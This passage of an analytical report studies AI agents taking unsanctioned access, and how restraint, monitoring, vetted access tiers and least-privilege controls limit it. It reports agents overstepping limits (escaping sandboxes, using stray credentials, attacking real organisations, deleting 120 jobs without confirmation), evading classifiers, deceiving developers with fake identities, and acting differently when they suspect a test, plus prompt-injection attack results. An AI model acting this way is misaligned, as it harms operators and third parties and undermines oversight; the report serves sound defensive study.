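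Ordinary safety training did not solve the problem of agents choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. It cut Ministral-8B's harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score also fell sharply, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful tasks and avoiding over-privileged tools in legitimate ones seem to be largely separate behaviors.

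The researchers also tried a written instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before escalating, which helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at the habit worked better. The models first studied worked examples, then practised with a reward that was highest for finishing with lower-privilege tools, and with the heaviest penalty for jumping immediately to a stronger tool. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% in one version and 18.9% in the version that reasons at length before acting. All three models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

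Even 18.9% is a poor result for an agent that holds administrator keys. The training and test scenarios followed the same design, although no scenario appeared in both sets, so the improvement might be smaller on real servers. The operator had made all six tools available, so the scores measure needless use of privilege rather than unsanctioned access.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Agents often run in a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests whether models go beyond it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

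The test is probably Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). Siren gives a model a routine task and places something that would help finish it outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave there far less often than earlier ones did. If the 3% figures come from this test, recent models often leave the sandbox but don't touch the credentials and files.

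Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, yet it used outside credentials or files about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can make a model much more restrained without taking away its skills, provided it behaves the same way in real work.

Operators can reduce the rate further. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures cut how often models reach outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would turn a rate of 25% into 1%. These measures include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. They may have worked better than Yang and colleagues' written instruction because a specific boundary is easier to follow than general advice about privilege, though O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested much stronger models. But clear rules don't guarantee restraint. In Anthropic's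 audit, Opus 5 behaved recklessly much less than earlier models but ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

### Restrictions in everyday use

Anthropic also monitors its models' work inside the company. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic says the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and that it found no sign of an independent goal.

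The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable, according to Anthropic, although this model used outside credentials or files in 39% of sandbox scenarios. It would be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5 is thousands of times more restrained at work than in tests. Every sandbox scenario contains a temptation, while most completions in everyday use offer nothing to misuse. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

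r = o × p × d

Here r is the rate that monitoring reports, o is the share of completions that give the model a chance to overstep, p is the probability that it takes one, and d is the share of attempts that the monitor catches. Suppose r is 0.01%. If one completion in a thousand offers a chance and the monitor catches half of the attempts, p is 20%. If one completion in ten offers a chance and the monitor catches every attempt, p is only 0.1%. Without good estimates of o and d, nobody can work out p from r.

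The units differ too, because one figure counts completions and the sandbox test counts whole scenarios. An agent may need hundreds of completions for one repair. If attempts occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, a task with 300 completions would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one, because 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 0.03. The two figures also cover different acts, one being the use of a stray credential and the other an attempt to get past a network restriction.

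At a rate of 0.01%, ten million completions would still include 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 attempts. Many would fail or do no harm, and how many a company can tolerate depends on how much damage the worst could do.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never oversteps. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

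(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model never oversteps in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of overstepping is about 3/n, provided that bound is small. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and three hundred show that it is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the model oversteps once.

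An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may be able to make a browser agent misuse its access, so restraint has to hold up against outsiders as well as against the agent's own shortcuts. Anthropic tested such attacks in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts when the model worked alone, and in none when Anthropic switched on auto mode, which looks for malicious instructions in what the agent reads and blocks dangerous actions. With no successes in 1,290 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate with auto mode is 0.23%.

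However, ten attempts in the same environment are not ten independent trials. Counting each environment as one trial raises the bound to 2.3%. In a similar test on coding agents, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5. If every attempt had had the same chance, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. The model's weakness was concentrated in a few scenarios, and an attacker who finds one of them can keep using it.

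Results may not carry over from one kind of work to another. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. Anthropic used different attackers in the two tests, which may explain part of the gap.

Three million trials would be feasible if each took a few seconds, but restraint matters most in long tasks. For example, the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations each took many hours. Each new model also starts without a track record. Anthropic released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between July and November 2026, so by the time anyone had completed millions of realistic trials on one, customers would probably have moved to another.

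Records of everyday use are larger than any test, but in most of them the model had no opportunity to attack an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, in the company's wider scan for intrusions, a first check found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. The other 472 million provide little evidence of whether a model would attack an outside system, because it probably could not reach one.

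### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Pogorelec adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

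In a hypothetical worst case, a model uses stray credentials half the time when it believes the work is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will observe a rate of 0.04 × 50% = 2%, which is lower than the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox. A low sandbox rate therefore cannot rule out this behavior, though there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 does this, and the 96% comes from a different test.

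A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often such suspicion affects a decision. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the models' behaviour.

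A model that suspects a test may also behave worse than usual, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking exercise with internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other developers.

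Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that attacks because it has decided, on weak grounds, that nothing is real could do the same at work. Good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test does not count in the same way, because the agent may not hold back elsewhere.

Newer models behaved better in these experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test.

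Some evidence supports the training explanation. Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5 and still scored better on Anthropic's alignment audit, which would be odd if suspicion were the main cause of good behaviour. Anthropic also says that its alignment tests for Opus 5 share no prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with the model's training, except where noted. This makes it less likely that the model just learned the tests.

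But a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic found cases in which Opus 5 was silently aware that something was grading it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation by running the same scenario many times, with some versions full of clues that it is a test and others with as few as possible. If the model behaved almost the same way in both, the explanation would look much stronger.

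Monitoring agents in real use avoids part of this problem, since a monitor can catch an overstep that no test predicted. But monitors depend on agents' actions and written reasoning to reveal what the agents are doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible and concluded that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

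### Opportunities that tests miss

A model might also pass every test because none gave it the right opportunity to misbehave. Suppose one task in a million gives an agent the administrator key to a whole company on a machine that keeps no logs. Three million tasks chosen at random would include about three such tasks. If the model behaved well in all three million, the 95% upper bound on its overall rate of misbehavior would be one in a million. But with only three trials of the dangerous situation, the upper bound for that situation would be 63%.

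They could instead build 300 versions of that situation, and if the model passed all of them, the bound would fall to 1%. But an unguarded key to everything looks like bait, so the model may suspect a test. The more a scenario focuses on the rare case that matters, the harder it is to make it look like ordinary work.

Even a model with no hidden aim may face a situation unlike anything in its training, and then nobody knows what it will do. If a model did have a hidden aim, it would have reason to behave well everywhere except in the one case where it meant to act, so even a very long clean record would be little evidence of what it would do in that case.

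### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the possibility that a model has hidden aims. Its section on misalignment covers catastrophic harm, such as harm from a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself outside the company. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs. If that is true, the absence of signs is evidence that the models don't aim to undermine oversight. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a severe hidden fault affects a model's behaviour across most situations. It is less sure about faults that appear only in particular contexts, but expects little harm from them.

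Anthropic also expects that a model would have to make several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one in time. Even a monitor with only a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, would miss all of ten attempts only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Having several chances to catch the model doesn't help when a single action is enough to cause the harm, as at PocketOS.

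*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also acknowledges limitations in its case, including that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes, and that faults confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised the first of these concerns. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that awareness of being tested might weaken the results of the alignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because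 the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

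In November, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but he complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company's risk ratings ultimately come down to impressions.

METR's reason for accepting the rating will get weaker as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that their models are safe because of their restraint, as Clymer and colleagues expected. Anthropic found Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at undermining oversight, though not as good as Mythos Preview. On METR's reading, the safety case for these models still rests mostly on what they cannot do, and the evidence for restraint is not yet strong enough to replace that argument.

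Limited capability is even less reassuring about ordinary unsanctioned access. A catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes would take skill and probably concealment, but any competent agent can delete a database with a key it happens to find. On the other hand, an agent that oversteps only to finish its task has less reason to hide its actions, so tests and monitoring should catch this behaviour more reliably. The fall from 39% to about 3% in the weakened sandbox is therefore stronger evidence about careless shortcuts than about deliberate misuse.

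## Can the skills be given to some agents and kept from others?

Developers and operators can choose differently for different agents. A developer can offer different models or different versions of one model, and an operator can give each agent different permissions.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model with different safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them. Anyone can use Fable, which runs behind strong classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply through a verification programme to use Mythos. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

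Anthropic built this arrangement over a few months. In April 2026, it tried out automatic cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 and opened its Cyber Verification Program to penetration testers and other professionals whose work the safeguards might block (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). In June, the month it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

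Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check files, search results and everything else the model reads, as well as what the user types. If they flag exploit writing, penetration testing or a search for flaws in compiled programs, Opus 4.8 may answer instead and continue to answer until the user switches back. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 also go to Opus 4.8. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

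Users get a weaker answer after a switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, limited to authorised defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Red gives them specialist models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, including privilege escalation and ways around a login.

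| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General, with safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself refuses them. The jump to 95% probably comes more from fewer refusals than from greater skill. OpenAI trained the specialist to refuse less. The specialist beat Sol at writing exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and also on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

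Applicants to Daybreak must prove their identity and describe their professional use. OpenAI also monitors accounts, requires legal attestations and, since September, has required individual members to use hardware security keys. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the extra information it collects to prevent all misuse. It was more cautious with its next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, which went at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

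Vetting gives AI developers a lot of influence over other companies' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

### What the tiers leave in place

The skill stays in the model's weights whatever tier a customer is on. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an idea of how much skill safeguards can hide. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and the institute did not plant a route through it. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models are general-purpose, and ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on.

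Vetting establishes who is using a model, but it doesn't stop an agent from taking a stray access key halfway through an authorised job. Classifiers can do a little more because they can check the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers turned off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers because classifiers are meant to block unsanctioned activity. The model then carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The classifiers might have stopped some of this, but they are less likely to stop an agent from logging in to a database with an administrator key, because that looks like ordinary maintenance.

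Vetted users also face the fewest classifiers, although their agents may work on sensitive systems. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards raises risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It trained its newest specialist model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, so the top tier depends partly on learned restraint.

### Falling back to a less restrained model

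When a classifier passes a request to a weaker model, that model may also be less restrained. Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Opus 5 alone and on the full system, which includes classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8. In the audit, another model tries to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. The full system did slightly worse on several measures because Opus 4.8, which is slightly less aligned than Opus 5, answered the riskiest requests. One of those measures was refusing to help with clearly offensive cyber work, where the full system still did better than earlier models.

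Anthropic nevertheless judged the full system safer and harder to exploit than Opus 5 alone. Opus 4.8 may be a little more willing to help an attacker, but its help would be much less useful. Anthropic adds that scores this low mostly reflect a model's willingness to help and are a poor indication of how much harm that help could do.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the size of both differences. Let q be the probability that a model goes along with a harmful request, and s the harm that its help would then cause. The expected harm is q × s, so falling back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 reduces it if

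q_4.8 × s_4.8 < q_5 × s_5,

which is the same as

q_4.8 / q_5 < s_5 / s_4.8.

Anthropic does not publish estimates of s, but its capability tests can serve as a crude substitute. Opus 5 wrote full Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8. If harm grows in proportion, the fallback helps as long as Opus 4.8 is less than six times as likely as Opus 5 to attempt one. The ratio is only about two for finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test. It is close to one for logging in with a key from a configuration file, because both models can do that easily, so any loss of restraint there makes the system more dangerous.

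The fallback therefore makes sense for exploit writing but could backfire in operations work. If the agent repairing the billing deployment reads a log that contains attack code and a classifier flags it, Opus 4.8 takes over the rest of the repair. Opus 4.8 acted recklessly more often than Opus 5 in Anthropic's audit, and it can use the administrator key just as well. An operator can prevent this by turning off automatic switching, so that the work pauses until somebody looks at it. For customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, a flagged request stops unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

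### Handing the job to a specialist

A company could instead use two models. A general agent without access skills would read the logs and write the code, and would give a specialist any job that needs access. GPT-5.6-Cyber is not quite this kind of specialist, because the general model it came from has many of the same skills.

Anthropic's Claude Security is closer. It scans a company's code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that Claude Security could use Mythos 5, and the product now runs on Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec notes that enterprise customers can use Mythos this way even if they are outside the verification programme. They get help with a defined job but not general access to the model.

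Dividing the skills between a general agent and a specialist helps only if something checks the requests that pass between them. The general agent can ask the specialist to do whatever it cannot do itself. If the specialist uses the administrator key every time another agent asks, the two together are as dangerous as one agent with all the skills.

The specialist could look up the ticket and the repair procedure itself instead of relying on the general agent's account of what the team authorised. Opus 4.7's false claims of authorisation showed that such accounts can be unreliable. The specialist could still believe a false claim. Anthropic's audit measures how readily a model accepts permission it cannot verify, so a developer can at least test for this.

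A general agent reads web pages and customers' email, where an attacker can hide instructions. Those instructions are unlikely to reach the specialist if it accepts only a table name, a column name and a ticket number, but a free-text request could include them. The specialist should return the result of the job and never the key, because the general agent could reuse the key for something else.

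A specialist that receives a fresh request might also be less inclined to take a shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that models became more likely to choose powerful tools after other tools had failed, and the specialist has not just been through those failures. This would need testing. But the specialist also knows less about the problem, so it might refuse a sensible repair because the general agent left out the detail that justified it.

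The arrangement also assumes that the general model lacks the skills, which is plausible for advanced exploit writing but not for using a password from a file. For jobs like the billing repair, most of the protection therefore comes from checking each request, and the company may not need a second model to do that.

### Software that holds the key

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its job requires, whatever its skills or inclinations. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

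Short-lived credentials apply the rule to time. A vault might issue a password that works on one database for fifteen minutes, which gives anyone who copies it far less time to use it than a ninety-day key would. If the administrator key in the billing company's configuration file had expired an hour after the colleague pasted it in, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But short lifetimes don't prevent mistakes by an agent that already holds a valid key, because fifteen minutes is plenty of time to make one.

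A company can avoid giving the agent the key by using a broker, a fixed program that performs the access step. To add the missing column, the agent sends the broker the name of the table and the change to make. The broker checks whether its rules allow this agent to make this change, and requests an engineer's approval if the rules require it. It then logs in with a key that only it holds, makes the change and reports the result. The agent needs no login skills, and it cannot copy the key, leak it to an attacker or use it for another job.

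A broker also enforces rules that an agent might convince itself it has satisfied. In one session from Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs. The jobs would not have been deleted if every deletion had to go through a broker that waited for the confirmation.

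OpenAI gives Daybreak customers similar advice. It recommends keeping security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and using permission profiles to limit which systems they can access and what actions they can take. It also strongly encourages customers to replace full access with a mode called auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can block destructive ones.

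These controls do not protect a company from a harmful action that its rules allow. A broker that lets the repair agent change tables will carry out mistaken changes as well as correct ones, unless it can check each change against a ticket. The agent can also bypass the broker by using a forgotten key. The broker may also have flaws, like the one in Artifactory that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment.

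### When the job is to manage permissions

An agent's permissions are hardest to limit when its job is to grant permissions to others. Suppose the billing company has an agent that creates accounts for new employees and gives them the rights they need. If the agent can grant any right to anyone, it can get around the limits on its own account by granting itself administrator rights, or by giving those rights to a new account and logging in as that account.

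The company could limit the permissions the agent can grant. For example, the agent might be able to let a new employee read the customer database but not change it, and it could never alter its own permissions. The limit works only if the agent cannot edit the rules that set it. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open them. An agent could prepare each change to permissions, and a person would have to approve it.

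These limits suit planned work, such as setting up twenty accounts for people who start on Monday. They work much less well after a break-in, when an agent may have to cancel and replace every credential in the company, including the administrators'. A low ceiling would stop it from finishing, and each wait for approval would give the intruder more time. An engineer approving two hundred changes at three in the morning may also stop reading them. The company could accept the delay, or it could let the agent work without approval and rely on its restraint until the emergency is over.

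## Which deployments can do without the skills, and which must rely on restraint?

A company can compare capability removal with learned restraint by estimating what unsanctioned access would cost it in a year:

expected loss = N × p × s × L

N is the number of tasks the agent does in the year, p is the share of tasks in which it attempts unsanctioned access, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. In everyday work, p will usually be far lower than in a test that tempts the agent in every scenario.

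Restraint lowers p. Removing the skills lowers s, because an agent that doesn't know how to use a key will fail even if it tries. Permissions can lower both s and L, since the system refuses more attempts and the successful ones give the agent access to less.

Removal also costs the company whatever legitimate work the agent can no longer do. If V is the yearly value of that work, and removal cuts the chance of success from s_0 to s_1, removal pays when

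N × p × (s_0 − s_1) × L > V.

Removing the skills is worth less when the model is restrained, because a small p shrinks the whole left side. The amount of work often makes no difference, because N cancels from both sides if the lost work grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

### Two invented cases

All the numbers in these two cases are invented. The first agent answers a million emails a year for a web shop. It attempts unsanctioned access in one email out of 100,000, or ten times a year, usually because an attacker hid instructions in the message. A fifth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $100,000 a year.

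Suppose removing the skills halves the chance of success, which saves the shop $50,000. The model also gets worse at explaining to customers why they cannot log in, so 2,000 of their questions go to human staff at $5 each. That costs $10,000, leaving the shop $40,000 better off.

The shop could instead give the agent an account that can read one customer's orders at a time and do nothing else. If this cuts the chance of success to 1%, the expected loss falls to $5,000, and the agent can still answer questions about logins. Removing the skills as well would still cost $10,000 but save at most another $5,000, so it wouldn't be worth the money.

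The second agent repairs 2,000 outages a year. It attempts unsanctioned access in one of every 200, because the usual procedure has often just failed. This also makes ten attempts a year, but half of them succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $1 million a year.

Removing exploit skills cuts an attempt's chance of success only from 50% to 45%, since most attempts use a stray key or a careless setting. It also makes the agent fail at 20 repairs, worth $3,000 each, that it would otherwise have completed. Removing credential handling as well cuts the chance of a successful attempt to 5%, but the agent then fails at 800 repairs. The table compares these options with training that makes attempts ten times rarer, and with protected backups that cut the loss from each successful attempt to $20,000. It leaves out the cost of the training and backups.

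| Option (invented figures) | Expected loss | Value of lost repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| No exploit skills | $900,000 | $60,000 | $960,000 |
| No exploit skills or credential handling | $100,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,500,000 |
| More restraint | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Protected backups | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| More restraint and protected backups | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

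The more thorough removal would save money if each success cost more than about $533,000, because 10 × 0.45 × $533,000 is roughly $2.4 million. A company whose agent can reach its only customer database may well face losses that large. But it would do better to move its backups out of the agent's reach, which costs much less than 800 failed repairs.

A real company could measure s by telling an agent to take access and counting how often it succeeds. It would have far more trouble measuring p, and L depends on details such as whether the backups share a volume with the live data. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether either kind of removal is worthwhile. If each success cost only $20,000, removing exploit skills would save $10,000 and give up $60,000 of repairs. If each cost $2 million, removing credential handling as well would save $9 million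 and give up $2.4 million of repairs.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula gives an average, and two companies with the same average can face very different dangers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting unsanctioned access in a given month. The company should expect one attempt a month on average. If the copies behaved independently, the chance of ten or more attempts in the same month would be about one in ten million.

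But copies of one model share their weights and often their instructions, so whatever provokes one may provoke them all. A software update might start returning the same unfamiliar permission error to every agent on the same night. In the extreme case, nothing happens in 999 months out of 1,000, and in the remaining month all 1,000 copies make an attempt. The average is still one attempt a month, but each successful attempt causes a greater loss when many happen together, because engineers who can restore one database in an afternoon cannot restore a thousand.

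The same problem can spread across companies. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which reports on a survey of 30 prominent agents, Staufer warns that a safety regression in one model could carry over to hundreds of agents.

The error is worse when a model waits for its chance. The formula multiplies averages, so it is reliable only if an agent is as likely to misbehave when a lot is at stake as when little is. Suppose that successful overstepping would cost $1,000 in all but one of a million tasks and $1 billion in the remaining one. The model oversteps only in that one task, and it always succeeds. The average p is then one in a million and the average L is about $2,000, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.2 cents per task. The actual loss is $1 billion over a million tasks, or $1,000 per task, which is 500,000 times as much.

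The measured p would look excellent until the loss occurred. More restraint training would not obviously help, because the model already behaves well wherever anyone checks. Removing access skills would not remove its ability to wait. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, lists secret keeping and careful, decisive action among the relevant capabilities, and neither is an access skill.

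Only a low s or a limit on L protects a company from such a model. Removal lowers s if the model needs an exploit to do the damage, but the model could also wait until it finds a stray key. A limit on L works in both cases. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the current best practice for agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The reason given is that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even inputs very similar to those in its training, and not that the model may have hidden aims.

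Some losses are easier to limit than others. A spending cap limits what an agent can waste on rented machines, and a protected backup lets a company restore a deleted database. But once an agent has sent customer records to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure. It can only limit the loss beforehand by giving the agent access to fewer records.

How quickly an agent can do damage also matters, since deleting a database takes only one command. In a 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require the model to act reliably for a long time and evade detection, but less reassurance about other harms.

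Estimates of p also go out of date. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, so a company that replaces its model every few months should not assume that p is the same for the new model.

### Seven deployments compared

The table applies the comparison to seven kinds of deployment. "Do without" means the model could still do the job if it lacked the skills. Each verdict is for a deployment whose operator has already tightened permissions as far as the job allows.

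| Deployment | Access skills the job needs | Would the job survive removal? | What the agent could still do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | None, if software looks up the customer's records | Yes | Use a password it finds in a message | Do without |
| Document and data analysis | None beyond arranged access to the files | Yes | Leak what it is allowed to read | Do without |
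| Coding in a disposable sandbox | Routine root access and downloads inside the sandbox | Yes, if only exploit skills go | Use any key left in the sandbox | Do without exploit skills |
| General computer use | Routine credential handling | No | Whatever the logged-in user can do | Rely on restraint |
| Operations and outage repair | All three, sometimes in open-ended use | Mostly, if only exploit skills go | Use stray keys and careless settings | Rely on restraint and limit losses |
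| Penetration testing and incident response | Open-ended escalation and credential handling for testing, an administrator's routine powers for response | Testing no, log analysis yes | Guess passwords, try keys it finds | Rely on restraint behind network barriers |
| AI research with cluster access | Compute provisioning within a quota, a few credentials | Yes, if only exploit skills go | Start jobs, use tokens it finds | Rely on restraint and hard quotas |

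### Jobs that need few access skills

A customer-service agent mostly answers questions such as where an order is, and software can fetch the answer after checking who the customer is. If a customer forgets their password, the shop's website can send a reset link, so the agent never needs to see or set a password. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that ran agents for real users and surveyed many others. They found that agents serving outside customers had particularly restricted workflows. These agents searched only chosen collections of documents, followed fixed sequences of actions, and needed a person's approval at critical steps.

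Removing the access skills in such a deployment would barely reduce the agent's usefulness, but it would also add little protection, because an agent with no credentials and no command line has almost nothing to use them on. A filtered model would help mainly if the operator had made a mistake, such as connecting the agent to the shop's whole file store.

Document and data analysis is similar, except that the agent often reads sensitive material. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always follows the same steps: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It needs patients' records but doesn't need to be able to get any others. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, so most questions of authorisation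 don't depend on the model's judgement.

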